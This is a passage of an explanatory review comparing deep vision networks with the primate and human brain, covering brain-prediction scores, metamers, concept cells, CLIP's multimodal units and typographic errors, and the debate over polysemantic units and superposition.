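According to these curves, increasing the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations raises the match with brain recordings from 0.42 to 0.44, and the match with behaviour from 0.39 to 0.47. The behavioural score measures whether networks confuse the same objects as primates do. Larger networks can make more human-like mistakes while their activations become only slightly more like the brain's.

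Untrained networks can match the visual system surprisingly well. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, fully convolutional networks already scored fairly high with random weights, while vision transformers started lower and needed more training to reach a similar level. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested dozens of very wide untrained networks on recordings from monkeys and people. Some convolutional designs came close to well-known trained models.

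Kuhn and colleagues, in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for convolutional designs that match the brain without any training of the weights. The resulting networks scored higher than trained classifiers. However, the search selected designs by how well they matched brain data, so in a sense the networks had learned from the brain through their design rather than their weights.

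A network with random weights can still predict neural responses because the fitted sum can draw on whichever of its thousands of units are useful. A convolutional network also preserves the positions of things in the image and combines nearby points, which reproduces part of how visual areas respond even before training. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network's score with that of an untrained network of the same design before attributing the match to learned features. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training improved the scores most for the inferior temporal cortex and least for V1.

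The best match also depends on the animal. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that a fairly shallow network, trained without labels on low-resolution images, best predicted the responses of mouse cells. Its predictions reached 90 percent of the consistency between individual mice, compared with 56 percent for a deep classifier often used to model primate vision. A comparison with monkeys therefore doesn't support general claims about how brains process visual information.

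### Different networks with similar scores

If very different networks predict a brain equally well, we can't tell from the score which one works most like it. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with scans of the human inferior temporal cortex and found that all nine matched it well after training and fitting. Khosla and Wehbe found that networks that had learned only from brain scans predicted the face, body, word and place regions about as accurately as a classifier trained on a million photographs. Networks can evidently acquire features that predict these regions without learning to classify objects.

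In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) looked for a test that distinguishes between such networks. They compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who watched more than a thousand short videos. With linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This is a fairly low standard because a single person's scans are noisy. Averaging the activity of several people's brains predicted the remaining person's activity much better.

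Höfling and colleagues then compared each model's pattern of matches across brain areas with the patterns found between people. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well and some distant areas poorly. A layer that works like V1 should predict the same areas well and the same areas poorly. If it predicts every area about equally well, it may just contain a large mixture of useful features. The brain patterns were very consistent between people, but no model's pattern agreed with them as closely. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores but matched the patterns of most regions poorly.

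A single network's Brain-Score can change considerably with little change in its answers. Huang and colleagues adjusted the weights of a trained vision transformer in directions that hardly affected its outputs, first to make it predict responses in the inferior temporal cortex better and then to make it predict them worse. Its score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while its top answer stayed the same for at least 94 percent of images. That difference of 0.101 is larger than the range across seven different designs, which was 0.074.

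Part of that change was specific to the images and recording sites that guided the adjustment. On new images and sites, the range was 0.039, or about half the range across designs. This is still large enough to affect rankings based on small differences between models. It also shows that two networks can give nearly the same answers but differ in how well their internal activations predict brain responses.

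### Images that people and networks treat differently

Prediction scores mostly come from ordinary images, but unusual ones can separate features that photographs combine.

A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations in one layer as a natural image does. It is generated with gradient steps, as in activation maximization. The process can start from noise, and the result need not resemble the natural image. Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested such images on people in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023).

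People often couldn't recognize metamers from late layers, although the network classified them like the original images. Metamers are a stricter test than fooling images, which only have to produce the right output. A metamer has to match a whole layer's response to the original photograph, so every later layer receives almost the same information as it would from the photograph. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they recognize objects, people should still be able to recognize the objects in its metamers.

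Other networks often failed to recognize the metamers too, so some of the differences each network is insensitive to are specific to that network, and the insensitivity is unnecessary for the task. Changes to training made the metamers more recognizable to people, but still not fully recognizable. The standard brain scores did not predict which networks had the most recognizable metamers. A network can predict brain responses to photographs well and still be insensitive to differences that matter a great deal to people.

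Adversarial images, by contrast, show a difference between artificial networks and people, because a change that people barely notice alters the network's answer. Training on such images reduces this difference. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, it also improved the match with brains and behaviour, by about as much as their curves predicted. However, a network with a high prediction score may still be sensitive to adversarial images.

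In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard ImageNet classifiers more often answered "elephant". Training a network on pictures with randomly repainted surfaces made it rely much more on shape, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images. This preference is a reason to doubt that an artificial unit and a biological cell detect the same thing when both respond to cat photographs.

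Linsley and colleagues measured a similar difference in ordinary photographs. They asked people to mark the parts that help to identify an object, and compared these markings with networks' attribution maps. The match was best for a network trained on adversarial images and dropped sharply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or watermarks. The comparison isn't exact, since an attribution map shows how sensitive the output is to small changes, while people marked what they considered important.

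The researchers then trained networks to produce maps more like the human ones. These networks also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex better, and their sensitivity to adversarial changes became more human-like. This supports the idea that accurate classifiers predict brain activity poorly partly because they use different features from humans.

### The dispute over prediction scores

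Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on such scores in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They argue that a network can predict brain responses while using different features from the brain, because the features of natural images are correlated. Suppose a cell responds to the shape of bananas and a unit responds to their colour. Both respond strongly to photographs of ripe bananas, so the unit predicts the cell's response well for those photographs but not for a picture of a blue banana. They want researchers to change one feature at a time, as experimental psychologists do, and they list many findings about human vision that the networks fail to reproduce.

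In a reply published with the article, James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that understanding vision requires models that can take any image as input, and a common set of tests for comparing them. In their view, the findings from psychology are useful additions to those tests, and a failure is a reason to improve the model. In another reply, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so one network's failure doesn't refute the others.

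The replies make a good case for continuing to build such models, but they don't strengthen the claim that a high prediction score shows a particular network works like the brain. Later results mostly favour Bowers and colleagues on that narrower point. Höfling and colleagues cite this criticism and recommend separating two uses of a network. Accuracy is enough for a tool that predicts brain activity, but a model of how the brain computes also requires controlled tests. The experiments with synthetic images on living neurons are controlled tests of this kind, although they mainly test whether a fitted model predicts a cell's response, not whether it calculates that response in the same way.

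### Physical differences between networks and brains

Several physical differences limit what a good match can show, even when the predictions are accurate.

A neuron sends out separate impulses, while a unit outputs a single number. Yamins and colleagues made the two comparable by averaging each site's firing from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This averaging discards the timing of individual impulses, which might carry further information. The results are still good evidence about preferred stimuli, which depend only on the average firing rate.

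Neurons are also noisy. Dividing a network's score by the noise ceiling makes it fair to compare average responses, but removes the variability that limits how well an animal can distinguish similar pictures. A network with a perfect score could still be much better than the animal at telling such pictures apart. Noise may also help determine which features develop. In Bricken's experiments, stronger noise during training left fewer units active at a time, and the networks trained with noise developed the detectors that resemble those in the visual system.

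Most image classifiers send signals only forwards, from the pixels to the output. The brain also has recurrence: signals loop within an area and travel back from later areas to earlier ones. A purely forward network can't show how a response changes as these signals return. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* describes CORnet-R, a network with loops within each of its four stages but not between them. The stages stand for V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

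Gokce and Schrimpf found that a related network with recurrence had an advantage when training data were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. Recurrence could still matter in the brain, since a score based on average firing may miss its effects. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, for example, signals from later stages were necessary for surround suppression, in which a stimulus outside a unit's usual receptive field weakens its response. Even so, networks without recurrence can be useful models of the average response to a briefly shown picture.

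The brain has many types of cell. A neuron usually either excites or inhibits all the cells it contacts, but an artificial unit can excite some units and inhibit others. Researchers therefore can't infer the brain's wiring from a network's weights or assume that a unit corresponds to one type of cell. Linear prediction doesn't depend on either assumption, because it predicts the response at each site from a mixture of units.

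Artificial and biological neurons also differ in how they learn. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, sends detailed information about errors back through every layer, and neuroscientists don't know of a mechanism in the brain that does exactly this. *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutengger, 2026) compared backpropagation with three alternatives meant to be more biologically plausible, using scans of three people who viewed 720 images. An untrained network matched V1 as well as one trained with backpropagation.

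These networks were small, and a companion study, *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026), describes three convolutional layers trained on a dataset with ten categories. It also reports that the ranking of the learning rules in higher areas differed between humans and macaques. A match in V1 is therefore no evidence that the brain learns by backpropagation. Yamins and colleagues' explanation doesn't require the brain to learn this way, since they argue only that evolution and development selected for good object recognition. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) extend the comparison from trained networks to learning. They use hierarchical optimization to predict how the inferior temporal cortex changes when monkeys learn new objects.

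The brain can't share weights across positions as a convolutional network does, because it has separate cells and synapses for each part of the visual field. A convolutional unit detects an edge equally well everywhere because of its design, so it can't explain how the brain does the same. Khosla and Wehbe point out that early and intermediate visual areas respond to similar features at different places, so weight sharing is still a reasonable approximation for those areas. Vision transformers have weaker built-in assumptions about position than convolutional networks, but in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments they eventually matched brain recordings about as well, so the match doesn't depend on a fully convolutional design.

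## Neurons that respond to one person or idea

The visual areas send signals to the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming new memories. Some cells there, which neuroscientists call concept cells, respond to one person in very different pictures and even to the person's written name. In 2021, researchers described units in an artificial network that also respond to both pictures and words. This is now the best-known parallel between the two fields.

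### Recordings from epilepsy patients

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from neurons in eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate where the seizures began, and fine wires at the tips picked up the impulses of nearby cells. In a first session, patients looked at an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers quickly identified which pictures had excited a cell, then ran a second session with three to eight different pictures of the person or thing in each. This session lasted about half an hour and included about 89 pictures, each shown six times for one second at a time.

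The team recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells whose signals they couldn't tell apart. Of these 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, but they responded on average to only 2.8 percent of the pictures.

To test for invariance, the researchers calculated how well each signal's response separated pictures of one person or thing from all the others. The score is the probability that a random picture of that person or thing produces a stronger response than a random other picture, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. A signal passed if its score was higher than the scores for 99 random groups of pictures. Fifty-one signals passed, with a median score of 0.94. Thirty-eight of them responded to people, and the rest to landmarks, animals or food.

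One cell in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with a score of 1, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show her. The letters of a name look nothing like a face, so a shared visual feature can't explain why the cell responded to both. Only eight of the 132 signals responded to both a person and the person's name, although the team did not test names in every session.

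A small group of cells in the hippocampus responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the cells may have responded to what the patient thought the building was, although the mistake also suggests that the buildings looked alike.

### Grandmother cells

Around 1969, the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students a story about a surgeon who removes every cell that represents a patient's mother, then turns to the cells that represent grandmothers. "Grandmother cell" became the name for a cell that responds to only one person or thing. Jerzy Konorski had proposed a similar idea in 1967 by extending Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy so that cells at the top would represent whole familiar objects. Both men assumed that several cells represent each object, so losing one cell would not erase the representation.

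Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not reading their results this way. Some cells responded to more than one person or object. A short session can test only a tiny fraction of what a cell might respond to. And they had quickly found pictures that cells responded to, which would be unlikely if each cell responded to only one thing. In Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025), Quian Quiroga says that if each concept had only one cell, the chance of finding it would be close to zero.

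Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things one cell responds to, using 1,425 signals from 11 patients. If a cell responds to a share a of everything the patient can recognize, and the patient sees S pictures, then

probability that the cell responds to at least one picture = 1 − (1 − a)^S

Their best estimate of a, the fraction of cells that respond to a given thing, was 0.54 percent. They assumed that an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, so each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion cells in the region, roughly five million would respond to each thing.

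For a typical session with 42 signals and 88 pictures, this estimate predicts 42 × (1 − 0.9946⁸⁸), or about 16 responsive signals, and about 18 pictures that excite at least one of them. The actual averages were 7.9 signals and 16.4 pictures. Fewer cells responded than predicted, and each responded to more pictures than predicted. This suggests that cells differ in selectivity, whereas the calculation gives them all the same a. Waydo and colleagues consider their estimate an upper limit, because electrodes miss cells that stay silent and the patients saw mostly familiar things.

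*An extension of the localist representation theory* still defends the older idea, arguing that grandmother cells are common in the brain. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so one could call it a cell for the pair. No experiment can prove that a cell responds to only one thing, because nobody can test everything.

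### Memory or appearance

Concept cells can also fire without a picture of their concept. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found 314 signals that each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name. Patients learned a short story built around such pictures and then retold it from memory. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their picture appeared as feedback. During deep sleep, the story's concept cells were active together again, but not in the order of the story.

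Attention can have a similar effect. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts*, studied 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of the cells responded to a picture of something else when the patient had to compare it with the cell's concept. The response of such a cell also depends on what the person is thinking about, so no picture can fully show what excites it.

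The surrounding situation seems to matter less. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) found that neurons responded similarly to the same person in two different stories. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026), patients compared pictures to answer questions such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures and 200 to different questions, but only 50 responded to specific combinations of picture and question.

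Some cells that seem to respond to concepts may instead respond to appearance. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They found 155 cells that responded selectively to certain people, 102 of them to more than one person. To measure how alike the faces looked, they used the activations of a face-recognition network that had no other information about the celebrities. For 42 of the 102 cells, the faces of all the people who excited the cell lay in one region of the network's map of faces.

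In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) reply that many of these responses could be false positives, because each photograph appeared only once and the threshold was low. This objection is serious because Cao and colleagues tested 1,577 cells at the 5 percent level, so about 79 would pass by chance. Their separate test for regions on the map probably removed some of these. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that the responses came too late to be part of perception, and that people who look alike may be linked in memory too.

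The dispute mainly concerns cells that respond to several faces. Facial features can't explain why a cell responds to a written name, or why one cell described by Arruda and Quian Quiroga responded to both an aeroplane and Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*.

### Units for people and ideas in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures from the internet and their captions. One side of the model converts a picture into a list of numbers, the other converts a caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied units in the last convolutional layer of the picture side. They looked at each unit's top dataset examples, images made by activation maximization, and the English words that excited it most when presented as pictures.

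Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the first of these multimodal units among the top dataset examples. It responded to photographs of spiders, people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting unit in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

Goh and colleagues sorted many of CLIP's units into families, including people, emotions, regions of the world, religions, holidays, brands and art styles. In an apparently random sample of 50 units, they could interpret 76 percent as responding to one theme. Another 18 percent responded to several things that seemed unrelated, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 6 percent. CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often identify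 photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no unit for the city.

To find out what weaker activations mean, Goh and colleagues divided a unit's range of activations into equal steps and collected images from each. Someone then labelled the images without knowing the activations. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images. When the activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90 percent of the images were related to him. The unit responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence.

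A unit for East Africa changed more abruptly with activation strength. Its strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, while middling ones seemed to depend mainly on people's ethnicity. Its top examples would therefore misrepresent its weaker, more common responses. The labels for the Trump unit show how often a strong activation means Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump the unit misses. Nearly all images produce activations close to zero, so the sample would include few of the missed pictures.

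Multimodal units can also occur in a model that learned only from text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) examines language models that receive pictures through an added component while their weights stay fixed. Some of their units respond to particular image features and make related words more likely in the model's output. Because these units were trained only on text, the added component must convert pictures into inputs they can already use.

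### What the cells and units have in common

The Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man unit both respond to photographs, drawings and written words. Both also respond, more weakly, to related things. Another cell, which responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, responded less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Goh and colleagues found a unit for Barack Obama that responded more weakly to Michelle Obama. Because of these associations, Goh and colleagues avoid calling their units grandmother neurons. They also worry that the term "concept neurons" would encourage people to read too much into the units, which they prefer to compare to topics.

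Familiarity seems to matter for both concept cells and CLIP units. Concept cells tend to respond to people and things the patient knows. Which people get their own unit in CLIP is partly random, but it also seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI had collected the training data in 2019.

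However, CLIP learned its associations from pictures and captions posted by many people, while a concept cell's associations depend on one person's life. CLIP's associations stay fixed unless someone retrains the model, but a concept cell's can change quickly. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe experiments in which researchers repeatedly paired a picture that excited a cell with one that didn't, and within hours the cell responded to both. CLIP's image encoder also can't do anything like remembering someone who isn't in view, because its activations depend only on the input image.

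Researchers know much less about any one cell than about a CLIP unit. Goh and colleagues had to check millions of images to find examples for the most extreme steps of a unit's range. The Jennifer Aniston cell's main test used 87 pictures. Niediek and colleagues have since followed cells for almost 24 hours, but their first session used only 100 to 150 pictures. If the Aniston cell had as many weaker associations as the Trump unit, a half-hour test would have revealed few of them.

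### When a written label changes the answer

CLIP is easy to fool because it responds to written words. Its finance unit responds to piggy banks and to dollar signs, so OpenAI could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs over the picture. A handwritten label on a real object can also change how the model classifies it.

To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then labeled the photographs with a simple classifier that takes CLIP's activations as input. The text changed 7 to 8 percent of the pixels.

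| Text added to the photograph | Wrong answer | How often the classifier gave it |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Written words can interfere with people's judgements too. In the Stroop test, people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP can't spend longer on harder cases, and Goh and colleagues found that it made very many errors on this test. But a person who sees "trash" written across a photograph of a dog can still report both the dog and the word.

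The difference probably comes from how the rest of the system uses the response. The classifier adds up activations from CLIP's last layers, so a unit excited by a word counts as evidence that the object is there. Concept cells don't have this role in recognizing objects. They start to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. A concept cell could therefore respond to a misleading name without making the person misidentify the object. The researchers showed names and pictures separately, so they didn't test how the Halle Berry cell would respond to her name written across a photograph of someone else.

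## Artificial neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things

Most of the CLIP units that Goh and colleagues sampled responded to one theme, but 18 percent responded to several things with no obvious connection. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A picture of its preferred stimulus may show only one of these things, so a label based on that picture would leave out the others. A well-known example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55), which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

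### Cats, cars and a V shape

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented the neuron 4e:55 as evidence that one neuron can combine unrelated concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of later research, quotes their description of a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The researchers had considered whether these things might share some subtle feature, but rejected the idea because the synthetic images for the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork.

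Six years later, Cammarata withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had seen the unit's example images hundreds of times without asking what single feature they might share. When he did ask, he saw a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These images are better evidence than more cats and cars would be, because the two interpretations predict different responses to them. If the unit detected cats and cars, we would not expect it to respond to a pool table.

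The first version of the essay stated that 4e:55 was "not a cat and car neuron" but a V-shape neuron. On 30 October 2026, Cammarata revised this to say that the unit does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature that connects them. The revised claim is weaker and fits the older evidence better. Detecting only a V shape would not require the whiskers and shiny bodywork that appeared in the synthetic images. It is also less clear how a V shape would explain the cat legs.

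People can find something in common between almost any few pictures, so testing a shared feature means checking both how many of the pictures that excite a unit have the feature and how many of the pictures with the feature excite the unit. Suppose 1,000 photographs in a hypothetical collection excite a unit strongly, 900 of them showing cats or cars and 100 showing other V-shaped things. The description "V shape" covers all 1,000, and "cat or car" covers only 900. But if the collection contains 20,000 photographs of V-shaped things, only 5 percent of them excite the unit strongly, so "V shape" would be a poor guide to its response to a new picture of a roof or shirt collar. The pool table and the train show that "cat or car" is too narrow, but they don't show how many V-shaped things don't excite the unit strongly.

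### Storing more features than units

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had a reason to expect units that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. A network may need to detect far more features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by representing each feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, and using more directions than it has units.

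Two units are enough to show how this works. Let them store three features: cats, cars and printed text. A cat gives the units activations of 0.87 and 0.5, a car gives −0.87 and 0.5, and text gives 0 and −1. (These units can have negative activations, as units in many language models can.) To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the results:

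reading = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂

For a picture of a cat, the value along the cat direction is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. The value along the car direction is −0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about −0.5.

| Picture | First unit | Second unit | Cat direction | Car direction | Text direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Text | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
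| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The second unit has the same activation for a cat as for a car, so its activation alone doesn't show which is present. Readings along the directions distinguish the two, because when only one feature is present, the wrong readings are all negative, and a later unit that turns negative values into zero removes them.

As the last row shows, when a cat and a car appear together, the value along each of their directions is only half what it usually is. If all three features appear, both activations are zero and the information about the features is lost. This matters little if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1 percent of pictures, only about 1 percent of the pictures with any of the three contain more than one, compared with 57 percent if each appears in half of all pictures.

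*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that learn such arrangements in training. Networks with two units had to store and reconstruct five features. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition also affects activation maximization. In the example, the second unit has an activation of 0.5 for a cat or a car alone and 1 for both together, so the search would produce a picture that combines the two, even though the unit only adds its responses to each and doesn't detect the combination. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) discusses a similar case in a real network, where the activations for an elephant and those for a pink ball add up to roughly the activations for a picture of both.

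However, a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that a unit responds to unrelated things from this one explanation of it. Suppose a network stores only cats and cars, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit again responds equally to both, but there are as many units as features, and each feature has a component of exactly 0 along the other's direction. The unit is polysemantic only because the features don't line up with the units. Mixing the units of a layer at random, as Bau and colleagues did, causes the same misalignment.

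Another possibility is that the unit detects one thing for which the observer has no concept. A comment on the same post imagines someone studying a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. The person concludes that it must be polysemantic, but the quantity is entropy, which physicists consider a single concept. Cammarata's reading of 4e:55 is a simpler case, since everyone knows what a V is and people had only looked for names of objects.

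The original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a different example. One layer has a unit that detects cars by combining windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, that unit's signal spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car signal in a combination of dog units, from which later units could recover it.

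Cammarata now rejects this too, because he finds that no later unit uses the combination, and stored information doesn't help a network unless it is used. This argument is stronger than the one about the V shape because it doesn't depend on what a person sees in a set of pictures. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind in the network and knows of no other published example. His argument removes the best-known evidence for superposition in one image network, but it leaves open whether other networks use superposition. The toy networks show that training can produce it.

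### How a unit acquires a second meaning

As an alternative to arbitrary packing, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a unit learns during training to detect new things, each related to what it already detects. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained unit might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but following its training would show how the first led to the second. The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP's units, which Cammarata co-authored.

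The two accounts lead to different predictions about small networks. If superposition is the explanation, each unit in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300, and reports that units in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one unit in a smaller network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for specific cars.

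He blames the confusing units in the original network on its architecture, which made the late layers work badly, and on weak tools, which made those layers look even worse. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the network's last layer. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he judges 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer to be easily interpretable. Because the number of units didn't change, this result is hard to explain if networks mix concepts mainly because they run out of units. The result depends, however, on his own judgement of what counts as interpretable.

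It also seems to conflict with the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which newer image networks were no easier for people to understand than InceptionV1. But their participants had only a few example images for each unit, while Cammarata had thousands of hours of practice and could follow units as the network trained. A unit that responds to a particular pose in both dogs and cars may be easy to recognize for someone who knows such units exist and hard for everyone else. Cammarata counts more than a hundred of these pose units in InceptionV1 and believes nobody had noticed them before.

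Comparing separately trained networks offers a check that relies less on expert judgment. If a network pairs cats with cars only because the two rarely appear together, another network could pair cats with teapots instead, but if cats and cars share a unit because of their shape, the pairing should recur. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues searched for such recurring units, which they named Rosetta neurons, by comparing where units were active in the same images. They found matches between networks trained for tasks as different as classifying images and generating them. The search shows that some groupings recur, but it gives no information about unmatched units.

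### Counting understandable units in language models

The dispute spread quickly beyond image networks because Cammarata also reported audits of language models, where researchers had thought that clean units were rare. The figures have changed enormously since 2023:

| Audit | Model | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | An automatic description predicts the unit's activations | 1.7% of units |
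| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The unit has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 random units |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

In the Qwen3-32B audit, another 7 percent of poles had two related functions, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

The first two rows at least cover the same model, GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 units. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference between the rows. But they use very different criteria. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started, a language model described each unit and then used the description to predict the unit's activation for every word in a set of texts. A unit counted if the correlation between predicted and real activations was above 0.7.

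A unit can easily have one main meaning and still fail that test. Cammarata describes a unit for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. In a text of 100 words, such a unit might have an activation of 10 for two words that refer to the *Titanic*, 3 for 30 words about other voyages, and 0 for the rest. The description "the *Titanic*" predicts a response only to the two words that refer to the ship. The correlation between these predictions and the real activations is 0.68, which is just too low to pass, even though the unit's strongest responses are all to the *Titanic*.

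Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers the essay a solid contribution but points out that the 1.7 percent figure and the later 90 percent figure are not directly comparable. Better tools probably account for part of the rise, since the 2026 audits used much more capable AI models. Measuring how much would require scoring the new descriptions with the old test.

The 90 percent figure also counts poles, not units. In many current language models, a unit's activation is the product of two numbers, called the gate and the up value:

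activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Since the up value can have either sign, the unit's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these two poles separately. This is reasonable, because the rest of the network can respond differently to each. But a unit can have two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, and both poles would still count as clean. In the earlier example with cats, cars and text, the first unit has a cat pole and a car pole, and the second has a text pole and a pole for both cats and cars. Three of the four poles have a single job, even though the network stores all its features in superposition.

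According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions, saying that the share depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. He recommends treating it as a rough guide. For strong activations, he puts the share of units that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent, based on small samples.

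He answers the second part of the objection by arguing that units that seem to respond to a mixture of things often turn out to respond to one. One unit in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses. The addresses contained words with "pr" when decoded, and so did the Bengali text when translated. The example is persuasive because the explanation was specific enough to be proved wrong if the decoded addresses had not contained "pr".

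According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is also concerned that researchers may understand some of what a unit does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. A unit for pointed objects could have a different role when a unit for socks is also active. No list of examples can rule this out, even if the unit has a good label.

#### Whether weak activations matter

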